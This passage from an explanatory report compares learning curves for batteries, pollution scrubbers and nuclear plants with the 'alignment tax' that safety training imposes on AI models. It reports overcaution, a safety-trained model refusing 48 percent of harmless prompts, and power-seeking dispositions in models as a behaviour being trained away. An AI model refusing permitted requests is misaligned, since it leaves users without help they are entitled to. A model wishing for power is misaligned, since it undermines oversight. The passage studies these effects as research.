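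Energy density makes a larger difference. The best commercial cells held about 200 watt-hours per liter in 1991 and more than 700 in 2018. To include this improvement, Ziegler and Trancik defined the service a cell provides as its energy capacity multiplied by its energy density:

price per unit of service = (price per kWh) / (energy density)

A 97 percent fall in the price per kWh leaves 3 percent of the original price, and dividing that by a 3.5-fold gain in density leaves less than 1 percent. This is why the learning rate for all cells rises from 20.4 to 26.6 percent when density is counted.

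In their formula, Ziegler and Trancik assume that buyers since 1992 have valued doubling a battery's energy density as much as doubling its capacity. They acknowledge that they had no survey of buyers to base the weights on, and present the formula as a first attempt. They also had to combine the average price of cells with the density of nearly the best cells on sale each year, because they did not know how many of each kind had sold. The higher rates may be reasonable for phones and laptops, but they are too high for a grid operator, who gains much less from a compact battery.

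Grid operators care more about how many times a battery can charge and discharge before it wears out. A battery that costs $140 per kWh of capacity and lasts 4,000 full cycles costs 3.5 cents for each kWh it delivers, ignoring interest and energy losses. If it lasted 8,000 cycles, each kWh delivered would cost half as much, even though the price per kWh of capacity would be the same. Some early researchers measured batteries by the total energy they could deliver over their lives. Ziegler and Trancik could not calculate a learning rate in that unit because too few comparable records of battery wear exist.

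### Why cells became cheaper

The same MIT group used a cost equation to study the causes, as it had for solar modules. In *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (2021), Ziegler, Song and Trancik compared cells from 1995–2000 with cells from 2010–2015. They kept the product roughly constant by looking only at high-density cells in one standard cylindrical size, the 18650, which is a little larger than an AA battery. The cost of making such a cell fell from about $810 to $210 per kWh.

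In simplified form, their equation is:

C = [QM + F + p₀(K/K₀)^(−b)] / (uQVy)

The denominator is the energy the cell stores, corrected for waste. Q is the electric charge the cathode can hold, u is the share of that charge the cell uses, V is the voltage and y is the yield. In the numerator, M is the cost of electrode materials and electrolyte per unit of charge, and F is the cost of the metal foils, separator and can. The last term is the cost of running the plant, as in the solar equation.

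Raising Q requires more electrode material, so it doesn't reduce the first term, but it spreads the costs of the can, the foils and the plant over more energy. Q rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours between the two periods, which by itself would have cut those other costs per kWh by 45 percent. The table shows how much each change contributed to the total fall.

| Change | Share of the fall in cost |
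|---|---|
| More charge in the same volume | 38% |
| Cheaper cathode materials | 18% |
| Cheaper materials and parts other than the cathode's | 21% |
| Larger plants and lower manufacturing costs | 14% |
| Fuller use of the cathode's charge | 9.5% |
| Less waste | 2% |
| Larger area of foil | −2.5% |

Ziegler and colleagues then assigned these changes to broader causes, attributing 54 percent of the fall to public and private research, 30 percent to economies of scale, 2 percent to learning by doing and 14 percent to other causes. Chemistry and materials science account for more than nine-tenths of research's contribution, or about half of the whole fall. Design changes such as thinner foils make up the rest of that contribution.

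The fall in cathode material prices was especially hard to attribute to particular causes. Researchers found ways to replace some of the expensive cobalt with nickel, manganese or aluminum, and suppliers built larger plants. But metal prices also moved for reasons unrelated to batteries, partly because most cobalt is a byproduct of copper and nickel mining. Ziegler and colleagues divided the saving equally between research, scale and other causes, then tried attributing all of it to each in turn. Research remained the largest cause in nearly every version.

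The 2 percent for learning by doing is less certain. Ziegler and colleagues credit the gain in charge density to research but say that better factory processes, such as rolling to compress the electrodes, probably contributed. They also note that the Japanese companies that made most of the early cells combined research closely with production, so any boundary between the two is somewhat artificial. Data from the 1990s are also sparse. Cells sold for an average of $2,140 per kWh between 1995 and 2000, far above the estimated cost of $810, probably because most of the cost data came from near the end of that period, when the price was about $990.

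Even so, the result resembles the one for solar modules, where research also contributed most, followed by scale and then, far behind, factory experience. MIT's *Reasons behind lithium ion batteries rapid cost decline* quotes Ziegler as saying that the contribution of research "didn't end when commercialization began". Costs might therefore have fallen less if a government had bought batteries but stopped paying for chemistry research, although some of the research was private and depended on sales.

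### From electronics to cars to the grid

Lithium-ion cells first sold in large numbers in portable electronics, where buyers would pay well for a light and compact battery. Electric cars became a second large market and power grids a third. Electronics companies had already paid for much of the early development, so car makers and grid operators started from lower prices than those of 1991. Governments had also funded research on batteries for cars and grids since the early 1990s, so the later markets did not depend entirely on the first.

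Such transfers are easier because a manufacturer can often put a new cathode material into an existing cell design without replacing the other parts or most of the production process. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this may have allowed companies to apply experience and economies of scale across different types of cell, while chemists adapted the materials to each use. They leave measuring this effect to later research. Japanese government data are consistent with their explanation but far from proof of it. After Japan began to report car batteries separately in 2012, their price fell much faster than most other battery prices for three years, and then more slowly.

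Which production a learning curve should count depends on how much experience transfers between products. Ziegler and Trancik treat 21.7 percent as an underestimate for cylindrical cells because it relates the price of those cells to the production of all types. That is right only if companies learn little about making cylindrical cells from making flat ones. If most of the experience transfers, the curve should count all cells, and the 24.0 percent rate, which counts only cylindrical cells, is too high. The same question would arise for a safeguard against biological misuse that reused methods from an earlier filter for cyberattacks.

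Grid storage has benefited from a cheaper chemistry, lithium iron phosphate (LFP), which uses no cobalt or nickel. LFP holds less energy per liter, which matters less in a shipping container beside a substation than in a phone. Ziegler and Trancik had predicted that battery prices might fall faster once buyers stopped demanding high energy density. In 2025, stationary storage became the cheapest part of the battery market, according to ESS News' *BNEF*.

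The cost of complete installations has also fallen. Large battery systems that can run at full power for four hours had an installed cost of about $140 per kWh in 2025, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). The cost fell by close to 30 percent that year and was about 95 percent below its 2010 level. This cost includes equipment and construction as well as cells, so it belongs on a different curve from the price of a cell or pack.

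Not all of the 2025 decline came from better batteries. Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* reports that Chinese factories could make about twice as many storage cells as the world needed. In *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), the research company BloombergNEF, which surveys battery prices each year, attributed the fall in pack prices to such overcapacity, strong competition and the shift to LFP. The shift to LFP can lower the average price even if no single type of battery gets cheaper. But BloombergNEF also argued that thinner profit margins did not fully explain the drop and that manufacturers had become more efficient.

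The average pack price then rose to $117 per kWh in BloombergNEF's latest survey, from December 2026. EconoTimes (2026), in *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5%*, reports that this was 5 percent above the 2025 price, which the survey now gives as $111, probably after adjusting for inflation. The price was still 92 percent below its 2010 level, and the only other annual increase since then came in 2022, when raw materials became much more expensive.

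| Battery packs | Price per kWh in 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary storage | $89 | +23% |
| Electric cars | $104 | +2% |
| All packs, China | $88 | +2% |
| All packs, Europe | $130 | −4% |
| All packs, North America | $145 | +16% |

Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) attributes the jump in storage prices mainly to China, where demand exceeded expectations, LFP cells ran short and materials became more expensive. Tariffs and the cost of local production raised prices in North America. Cumulative production kept growing in 2026, so a learning curve alone would have predicted another fall.

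Manufacturers are also moving factory capacity between markets. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that LG Energy Solution, SK On, General Motors and Tesla have cut their output of car batteries in the United States and turned to grid storage. This should ease shortages, and BloombergNEF expects the average price to fall again in 2027. The shift would also make a learning curve for grid batteries alone misleading, because the curve would leave out the years of experience that factories and workers gained making car batteries.

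## Scrubbers and nuclear plants as tests of whether protection gets cheaper

People buy solar panels and batteries for what they supply, but a safeguard mostly benefits people other than the company that pays for it, so its cost may change differently over time. Two long records of the cost of protection come from power plants. Scrubbers, which remove sulfur from coal plant exhaust, became cheaper after early problems. Nuclear plants, which need expensive structures and procedures to prevent accidents, became more expensive in most countries as companies built more of them.

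### What a scrubber does and who buys one

Coal contains sulfur, from less than 0.5 percent of its weight to more than 5 percent. Burning it produces sulfur dioxide, a gas that irritates the nose and throat and causes acid rain. In a wet scrubber, the exhaust passes through a mixture of water and limestone. The sulfur dioxide reacts with the limestone and with oxygen to form gypsum, a solid that the plant can sell or throw away:

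SO₂ + CaCO₃ + 2H₂O + ½O₂ → CO₂ + CaSO₄·2H₂O

Scrubbers remove sulfur dioxide from a power plant's exhaust, a process engineers call flue-gas desulfurization. Older wet scrubbers removed about 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, and newer ones can remove 98 or 99 percent. Scrubbers produce no electricity, so a utility has little reason to install one unless someone forces it to.

Scrubbers existed long before they were widely used. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) reports that London's power stations used them as early as 1926. But in 1971 American power plants had only three commercial units, although the government had been paying for research since 1955. Demand came from the law. Congress ordered national air quality standards for sulfur dioxide in 1970, and a 1971 rule limited emissions from new coal plants, though utilities could still meet that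 limit by burning low-sulfur coal. A stricter rule in 1979 required new coal plants to remove 70 to 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide whatever coal they burned, which in practice meant installing a scrubber.

Rubin, Yeh and colleagues (2004), in *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies*, found the same pattern abroad, with scrubbers spreading in each country once the rules became strict enough to require or encourage them. Japanese utilities installed the first modern scrubbers in the late 1960s, and Germany required them at all its large coal plants in the 1980s because acid rain was killing forests.

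Coal plants also emit nitrogen oxides. A process called selective catalytic reduction turns these into nitrogen and water by injecting ammonia into the exhaust and passing the mixture over a catalyst. Japan began requiring strict control of nitrogen oxides in the 1970s, and Germany did so in the mid-1980s. American limits were loose enough for utilities to meet them with better burners, and no American coal plant used the catalytic process until 1993.

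### Learning rates at a fixed level of removal

The price of a scrubber depends on the size of the plant, the sulfur in its coal and the share of sulfur dioxide the scrubber has to remove. When these vary from year to year, the average price can change even if the technology doesn't. Rubin and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing cost estimates for the same job at different dates. They used design studies that the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Electric Power Research Institute had repeated over the years with consistent assumptions. Each study estimated the cost of a scrubber that removes 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide from a 500-megawatt plant burning high-sulfur coal. Where the assumptions differed slightly, they adjusted the costs with a computer model of a power plant. They then plotted the results against the total capacity of plants with scrubbers worldwide, and did the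 same for nitrogen oxide controls.

| | Sulfur scrubbers | Nitrogen oxide controls |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pollutant removed | 90% | 80% |
| First cost in the series, per kilowatt (1997 dollars) | $254 in 1976 | $105 in 1983 |
| Learning rate for the cost of building | 11% | 12% |
| Learning rate for the expected cost of operating | 22% | 28% |

The starting costs come from *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis* (Rubin, Taylor and colleagues, 2004). At $254 per kilowatt, the scrubber for a 500-megawatt plant would have cost $127 million. At a learning rate of 11 percent, the cost halves after about six doublings of capacity. Taylor and colleagues report that it did halve in about twenty years.

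The operating figures are less reliable because they come from engineers' forecasts for new plants. For nitrogen oxides, engineers first assumed that a catalyst would last about a year, because manufacturers guaranteed no more than that. Catalysts lasted much longer, so expected costs fell partly because the early forecasts had been too cautious. Rubin and colleagues treat 28 percent as an upper limit. Taylor and colleagues had better evidence for scrubbers, from the records of 88 American plants that had each run one for at least twelve years. They found that the cost of operation, maintenance and supervision fell by 17 percent with each doubling of the electricity generated with scrubbers.

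Staff at these plants had plenty to learn. In early scrubbers, solids built up until they blocked the equipment, and some utilities had to shut a unit down after a few days and clear it with jackhammers or dynamite. In the late 1970s, boiler operators supervised by a mechanical engineer typically ran the scrubber. By the 1980s, utilities were hiring chemical engineers or training staff to specialize in scrubber chemistry.

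The learning rates for the cost of building these controls, 11 and 12 percent, are lower than the 26 percent for solar modules but close to those of many other products. Rubin and colleagues cite a median of 16 percent for energy technologies. Equipment can therefore become cheaper at an ordinary rate even if the law creates nearly all the demand for it. However, the estimates rest on few data points and are based on what utilities paid, so some of the fall may have come from competition among vendors. Rubin and colleagues examined the technical changes behind the lower costs, such as simpler designs and better materials, and concluded that innovation was the main cause.

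Fixing removal at 90 percent also leaves out improvements in the protection scrubbers provide. A scrubber that removes 98 percent of the sulfur dioxide removes only 9 percent more than one that removes 90 percent, but it lets through only a fifth as much. The omission therefore matters far more if the aim is to limit the remaining emissions than if output is measured in tonnes removed.

### Costs that rose before they fell

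The 11 percent learning rate describes the period from 1976, before which costs rose. *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models* (Yeh and Rubin, 2011) reports that the cost of early scrubbers rose as much as fivefold before it began to fall in the 1980s. Developers had based the first estimates on small test units, assuming that cheap materials would be adequate and that problems such as corrosion would be easy to control. The first full-size scrubbers were unreliable, and engineers had to redesign them at much higher cost.

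Some of this increase came from making the scrubbers work as buyers had expected. An early scrubber that kept breaking down cost less but removed less sulfur over a year, so its price understated the cost of reliable 90 percent removal. Yeh and Rubin also suggest that the deadlines contributed, because utilities installed first-generation equipment quickly to comply with the new rules and had little time to learn from it.

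Cost estimates for nitrogen oxide controls at American coal plants rose and fell in a similar way before any of those plants had installed them. Engineers first extrapolated from Japanese plants that burned oil and gas, then raised their estimates to account for dirtier American coal. They lowered the estimates after a decade of experience in Japan and Germany. Costs also rose at first for some gas, wind and solar technologies, so the pattern isn't limited to pollution control.

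This makes early data a poor basis for a forecast. Someone who calculated a learning rate for scrubbers in the mid-1970s could have concluded that they would only get more expensive, while someone who relied on the developers' first estimates would have expected them to be cheap from the start.

### Whether regulation drove the innovation

A law can create demand for scrubbers without making anyone improve them. To find out whether inventors responded to regulation, Taylor and colleagues collected 2,681 American patents related to sulfur dioxide control, issued between 1887 and 1997. Inventors filed no more than four a year before the late 1960s, despite public research funding, and at least 76 a year after 1970. Filings peaked around the time of major new rules and again in 1988, when Congress was considering an acid rain bill that did not pass. Experts told the researchers that companies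 had been preparing for the bill.

The 1979 rule also changed what people invented. Washing coal before burning it removed less than 30 percent of its sulfur, which was no longer enough for a new plant, and patents for washing methods dropped sharply. Research expanded on dry scrubbers, a cheaper type that could meet the standard for low-sulfur coal.

Taylor and colleagues then compared the number of patents each year with the timing of new rules and with public research spending. In a narrower set of 1,237 patents, the timing of rules, including the failed bill, accounted for 64 percent of the variation. In the full set, it accounted for 39 percent and research spending for 4 percent. The 64 percent probably overstates how well regulation would predict invention, because the researchers had to judge when inventors were likely to be responding to each rule. But the jump in filings around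 1970 is too large to depend on those judgments.

The 4 percent does not show that public research was useless. Spending peaked in 1975 because the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to prove to reluctant utilities, and to the courts, that scrubbers worked. Taylor and colleagues describe a government-funded test site at the Shawnee plant as key to the scrubbers now used worldwide. Patents also don't record everything engineers learn from such a site. The evidence suggests that research alone produced few commercial inventions until utilities had to buy scrubbers, and then became much more useful.

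Inventors may have focused on improving what the rule rewarded. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, used data from individual plants and found that the scrubber requirements before 1990 led to inventions that lowered operating costs, but found little evidence that those inventions made scrubbers remove more sulfur. This is to be expected, because a utility that has to remove 90 percent gains nothing from removing 95. Taylor and colleagues, however, report that the best new systems had reached 95 percent by 1989. Both findings can be true, since Popp was testing the effect of patents, and better removal could have come from other changes or from equipment that few plants had installed.

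A strict rule does not always produce the technology it requires. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) contrasts scrubbers with California's 1990 requirement for zero-emission cars. The state had to scale back that requirement because automakers could not build such cars at a reasonable cost. Scrubbers were crude in 1970, but they had existed for more than forty years. Lithium-ion batteries did not go on sale until 1991, a year after California issued its rule.

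### The rising cost of nuclear plants

Scrubber costs began to fall after about a decade, but American nuclear plants kept getting more expensive for much longer. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied 107 of these plants and calculated a learning rate of minus 115 percent, which means the cost per kilowatt more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. They used the overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction.

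Earlier studies had also found rising costs. Koomey and Hultman showed in 2007 that American costs rose both before and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down. In 2010 Grubler described the French program as a case of "negative learning by doing", even though France built its plants comparatively quickly. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* shows that costs rose less in France than in the United States, where they reached nearly $11,000 per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars, for plants under construction at the time of the accident.

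Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, objected that earlier research had concentrated on the United States and France and covered only 26 percent of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, adding Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. Costs had fallen in South Korea and in the early American program, and they concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Ted Nordhaus (not the economist William Nordhaus) argued in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that only the United States had seen dramatic cost increases.

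Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected this conclusion, objecting mainly that overnight costs leave out interest, which grows with every year of delay. According to figures that Eash-Gates and colleagues cite, interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 percent for those begun a decade later. At those shares, total cost would nearly double even if the overnight cost stayed the same.

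Koomey and colleagues also questioned the data. The French figures came from a national audit that omitted engineering and other expenses worth €10 billion, out of about €83 billion. The early American reactors were demonstration plants, mostly far smaller than later ones, or plants that suppliers sold at a price agreed in advance. South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs appeared to fall since 1970, and its figures came from its own utility and had not been independently audited.

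The critics have the better case about the general trend, since costs rose almost everywhere after 1970 even in Lovering and colleagues' data. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, also covers seven countries and finds that costs turned from falling to rising in the late 1960s and 1970s, in many places before Three Mile Island. But the claim that rising costs are not "inherent" is narrower, and a single country with falling costs would be enough to support it. South Korea may be that country, if its figures are right. For learning curves, it matters more that both sides agree the trend depends on each country's institutions and rules. Lovering and colleagues themselves wrote that nuclear power has no "single or intrinsic learning rate".

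### How much of the increase came from safety

Eash-Gates and colleagues tested whether costs fall when builders repeat a design. Industry guidelines assume that they do, and published forecasts use learning rates of 1 to 10 percent. The researchers examined the four standard reactor designs that American utilities had installed most. All four became more expensive as utilities built more of them, and in three cases the first plant was the cheapest. However, plants with the same reactor design were not identical, because the rest of the plant could differ.

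The group then examined how the cost of one common design changed between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings on the site, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. A government database from the time listed several causes that reinforced one another: new safety rules kept changing the designs, builders had to redo finished work, managers were preoccupied with inspections, and morale was low.

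To separate these causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues wrote a cost equation for the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. The building's direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they divided up the increase using the same method as the studies of solar modules and batteries.

Until 1987 the building's design stayed the same, and the main problem was labor. Workers came to install 40 percent less steel and 50 percent less concrete per hour. Productivity also fell in the rest of the construction industry, but five to six times more slowly. Interviews at nuclear sites found that skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for materials or tools or because several crews needed the same space.

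Most of the increase came after 1987, with the AP1000, a new reactor design. It can cool itself in an emergency using natural air flow, so it depends less on operators. To let the air through, engineers separated the steel shell from the concrete around it. Each layer then had to support itself, and the steel became five times thicker.

Over the whole period, the researchers attribute about 30 percent of the increase to research and design changes and about 70 percent to what happened on the building site. Of that 70 percent, they attribute about 30 percentage points to safety inspections and procedures that slowed the work, and the other 40 or so to declining productivity that no safety rule had directly required.

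The 30 percent figure may understate safety's share of the rise in nuclear costs. The study counts the thicker steel as a design change, though it was partly a safety measure, and some of the lost productivity may have been an indirect result of regulation. The containment building also accounts for only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, and other parts may have become more expensive for different reasons. The study does show that badly run construction sites added substantially to the cost of the building, through problems such as missing tools that safety rules cannot explain.

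### Conditions under which protection gets cheaper

A scrubber is a separate piece of equipment with its own price, but reactor safety is part of the whole plant design, so the price of a nuclear plant combines power generation and safety. A classifier attached to a finished AI model is more like a scrubber, while refusal training is more like reactor safety because it changes the model itself.

A scrubber's output is also easier to measure than a reactor's safety. An engineer can compare the sulfur dioxide entering and leaving a scrubber and calculate the cost per tonne removed. A safer reactor lowers the chance of an accident that most plants will never have, and nobody can count the accidents a thicker wall prevented. Rubin and colleagues could therefore measure the cost of a constant level of protection, but the nuclear studies recorded the cost of plants whose level of protection kept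 changing. The learning rate of minus 115 percent is for building American nuclear plants, and the rate for a fixed amount of reactor safety is unknown.

Nuclear builders may have been learning even as costs rose. Yeh and Rubin describe a study by Cantor and Hewlett which found that American nuclear construction firms benefited substantially from experience, but that new regulations added more to costs than experience saved. Sulfur rules also changed, in 1971, 1979 and 1990, but they set numerical limits that vendors could design for, and those of 1971 and 1979 applied to new or heavily modified plants. Nuclear regulators changed requirements while crews were building. Some of those changes may have been worth their cost, particularly after Three Mile Island, but they made it harder for builders to reuse what they had learned.

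Koomey and colleagues instead emphasize the contrast between mass-produced goods and plants built on site. This helps explain why solar modules became cheaper and reactors did not. It fits scrubbers less well, because they are also large and have to suit the plant they serve. In the United States, repeating a design was not enough to lower reactor costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research finding that costs fell in France when the same firm built several plants of the same model. They also cite a study finding that costs in Japan stayed stable from 1980 to 2011, partly because of supportive national policies. In these cases, the builder or the policies carried over from one plant to the next along with the design.

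## The capability that models lose to safety training

Rubin and colleagues could track the price of scrubbers over time, but refusal training changes the model itself, so it has no separate price to track. Researchers instead test a model on mathematics, science or programming problems before and after safety training, and count the drop in its score as the cost. A learning curve would require repeating this comparison on successive generations of models, at a constant level of safety. Nobody has published such a series for the leading commercial models. The evidence consists of single comparisons, mostly on small models that anyone can download, and a few studies of how the drop depends on a model's size.

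### Early results on small and large models

Early measurements reviewed in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) suggested that the alignment tax shrinks as models grow. In 2021, Askell and colleagues found that large language models lost little capability when a written prompt steered them toward helpful and harmless answers. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that training with human feedback had lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public language tests. They reversed much of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining into the later training. The same year, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models of several sizes to be helpful and harmless. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, lost capability, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion gained it.

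These results compare models of different sizes at a single point in time, so at most they show an economy of scale. To detect learning, researchers would have to compare models of the same size trained with methods from different years.

Lin and colleagues treated the tax as a kind of forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model already knew. They averaged the model's parameters from before and after the human-feedback training, which restored some of the lost capability. But averaging can also undo some of the safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tested averaging on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. Safety training had lowered its score for following instructions from 64.3 to 57.3, and averaging raised the score to 61.7, recovering 63 percent of the loss. Safety training had also raised its score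 for refusing harmful requests from 44.8 to 90.5, but averaging lowered that score to 66.7, erasing 52 percent of the gain.

### What refusals cost a reasoning model

By 2025, researchers had turned to reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained to reason. The team measured its accuracy on three sets of mathematics and science problems, trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, and measured its accuracy again.

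They did this with two sets of refusals. In DirectRefusal, the same short piece of reasoning came before each refusal. In SafeChain, the refusals followed long chains of reasoning that another model had written.

| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
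| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The model lost 7 points of accuracy with SafeChain and 31 with DirectRefusal. The 31-point loss left it worse at these problems than before it was trained to reason. In Leike's terms, the lost accuracy was a large performance tax. The development tax was tiny, since the safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips.

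SafeChain lowered accuracy by about 0.24 points for each percentage point of harmful answers it removed, and DirectRefusal lowered it by about 0.52. This doesn't show that SafeChain sacrifices less accuracy for the same safety, because the last harmful answers may be the hardest to remove. A fair comparison would bring both versions to the same rate of harmful answers. The accuracy figures are also noisy, since one of the three tests has only 30 problems.

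The tax also varied between models. After training on SafeChain, a second reasoning model, DeepSeek32B, lost only 1 point on a test of graduate-level science questions, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. A third, LIMO32B, lost 8 points and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. All three started from the same ordinary model and differed in how their developers had taught them to reason. Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek32B lost so little because a closely related model had written the reasoning in SafeChain, so it would have resembled DeepSeek32B's own.

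### What later methods recover

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that suspicion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before training a model on a set of refusals, they had the same model rewrite the refusals in its own words. If a rewrite rambled or commented on the instructions, they used the original instead.

Two other groups changed the training procedure. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, they calculated one change to the parameters that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning, then removed any part of the safety change that would have harmed reasoning. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used a few hundred examples of general tasks to estimate which changes would damage general abilities, then removed those changes from the safety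 training.

The table gives scores before safety training, after an ordinary version of it, and after the new method.

| Model, with training data or test | Before | Ordinary safety training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues: 7 billion parameters, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| The same model, STAR-1 data | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| The same model, R1-ACT data | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 |
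| Sun, Liu and colleagues: 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion parameters | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues: 7 billion parameters, following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| The same model, general knowledge | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

Rewriting the data recovered 77 percent of the loss with DirectRefusal and 58 percent with R1-ACT, but only 20 percent with STAR-1, which had caused a smaller loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues recovered nearly all of the loss, and two of their three models ended up slightly better than they started. They also applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

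The methods that reduced this loss had drawbacks. With DirectRefusal, rewriting raised the average share of unsafe responses in three tests from 0.5 to 3.7 percent. The method of Sun, Zhang and colleagues took 61 percent longer to train than ordinary fine-tuning on the same safety examples. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter model on harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones. The version that kept its reasoning ability refused 48 percent of them, compared with 5 percent before safety training. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced false refusals to 22 percent, with a small loss of safety. False refusals make a model less useful even if its mathematics score has not changed.

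These papers used different models, capability tests and definitions of safety, so their results don't establish a trend. The reported capability loss fell from 7 or 31 points in 2025 to almost nothing by late 2026, but much of that drop may reflect the kind of safety training studied. Huang and colleagues studied a harsh form, while the ordinary training that Sun, Liu and colleagues used for comparison was reinforcement learning, a milder form that lowered capability by only 1 to 4 points.

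### A geometric account of the tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of why the tax might shrink in larger models and why it might stop shrinking. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. Safety training pushes the points along the safety direction. This also changes any capability whose direction overlaps with the safety direction, but leaves capabilities at right angles to it unaffected.

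For a single capability, the tax rate is:

τ = cos²α

Here α is the angle between the two directions. The rate is zero at 90 degrees and 0.25 at 60 degrees. Training can push the points only so far before it changes the model too much. Within that limit, developers can get a share √(1 − τ) of the greatest possible safety gain without affecting the capability, which is 87 percent at 60 degrees.

Some overlaps reflect the subject matter. Knowledge of poisons, for instance, might be useful to a toxicologist and also be what safety training tries to keep the model from sharing. Other overlaps are accidental. A model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so it has to squeeze their directions together. A wider model, with more dimensions, has more room to separate them. Under simplifying assumptions, Young derives approximately:

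τ = τ₀ + m/d

The first term, τ₀, is the irreducible tax from real overlaps. In the second, m is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only by accident, and d is the number of dimensions. Suppose τ₀ is 0.05, m is 100 and d is 1,000, which gives a tax rate of 0.15. Doubling the width three times lowers it to 0.10, 0.075 and 0.0625. The rate falls by 33, 25 and then 17 percent as it approaches the floor of 0.05, rather than by a constant percentage as in Wright's law. If wider models also gain capabilities in proportion to their width, m/d stays the same and scaling doesn't lower the tax.

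Young suggests testing the theory by measuring the loss on each task in models of increasing width. The overlap would be accidental for tasks whose loss keeps shrinking and real for those whose loss levels off. The theory is consistent with several earlier experiments, but Young does not count this as evidence because other geometric models would fit them too. One weakness of the definition is that squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the rate is the same whether a push toward safety lowers a capability or raises it. A high τ therefore shows that safety and capability are entangled, but the result could be a large tax or a large bonus.

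### The effort needed to reach a fixed safety target

Canale took a more empirical approach and measured the effort needed to bring models of different sizes to the same safety target. This is like comparing scrubbers that all remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide. Canale calls the effort the alignment burden and proposes that it follows a power law:

B = aN^α

N is the model's size, a sets the overall level of effort, and α is now an exponent, not an angle. If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model, so safety takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows with model size, and the share rises if α is above 1. The formula looks like Wright's law, but N is the size of a single model, not the number of models developers have made. Learning would lower a or α as methods improved from year to year. Canale estimated the exponents for particular methods but did not track them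 over time.

The first estimate uses data from Howe and colleagues, who trained eight small text classifiers, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, to resist attacks. They repeatedly altered texts to fool each classifier and trained it on the altered texts. For classifiers that detect spam, Canale calculated how much computing this took to reduce the attacks' success rate to 10 percent or less. The exponent was 0.60, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.78.

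With this exponent, a model twice as large needs 52 percent more computing to reach the target. Pretraining computing for these models grew in proportion to their size, so safety training as a share of pretraining fell by 24 percent with each doubling of model size, from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. The 24 percent figure is close to the learning rate for solar modules, but it reflects increasing model size rather than accumulated experience. It may also overstate the decline, because the smallest models went through 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, which probably inflated the computing used for small models. When Howe and colleagues trained with a weaker kind of attack, no model met the target, so Canale could not calculate an exponent for that method.

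In a second study, Canale trained seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using the same method at every size. Each training run started from a released model that had not had safety training and continued until the model met a target for one kind of bad behavior. The model's score on a general knowledge test also had to stay within 2 points of its starting value.

| Behavior to correct | Target | Exponent | 99% interval |
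|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | At most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Stating risky dispositions, such as a wish for power | At most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
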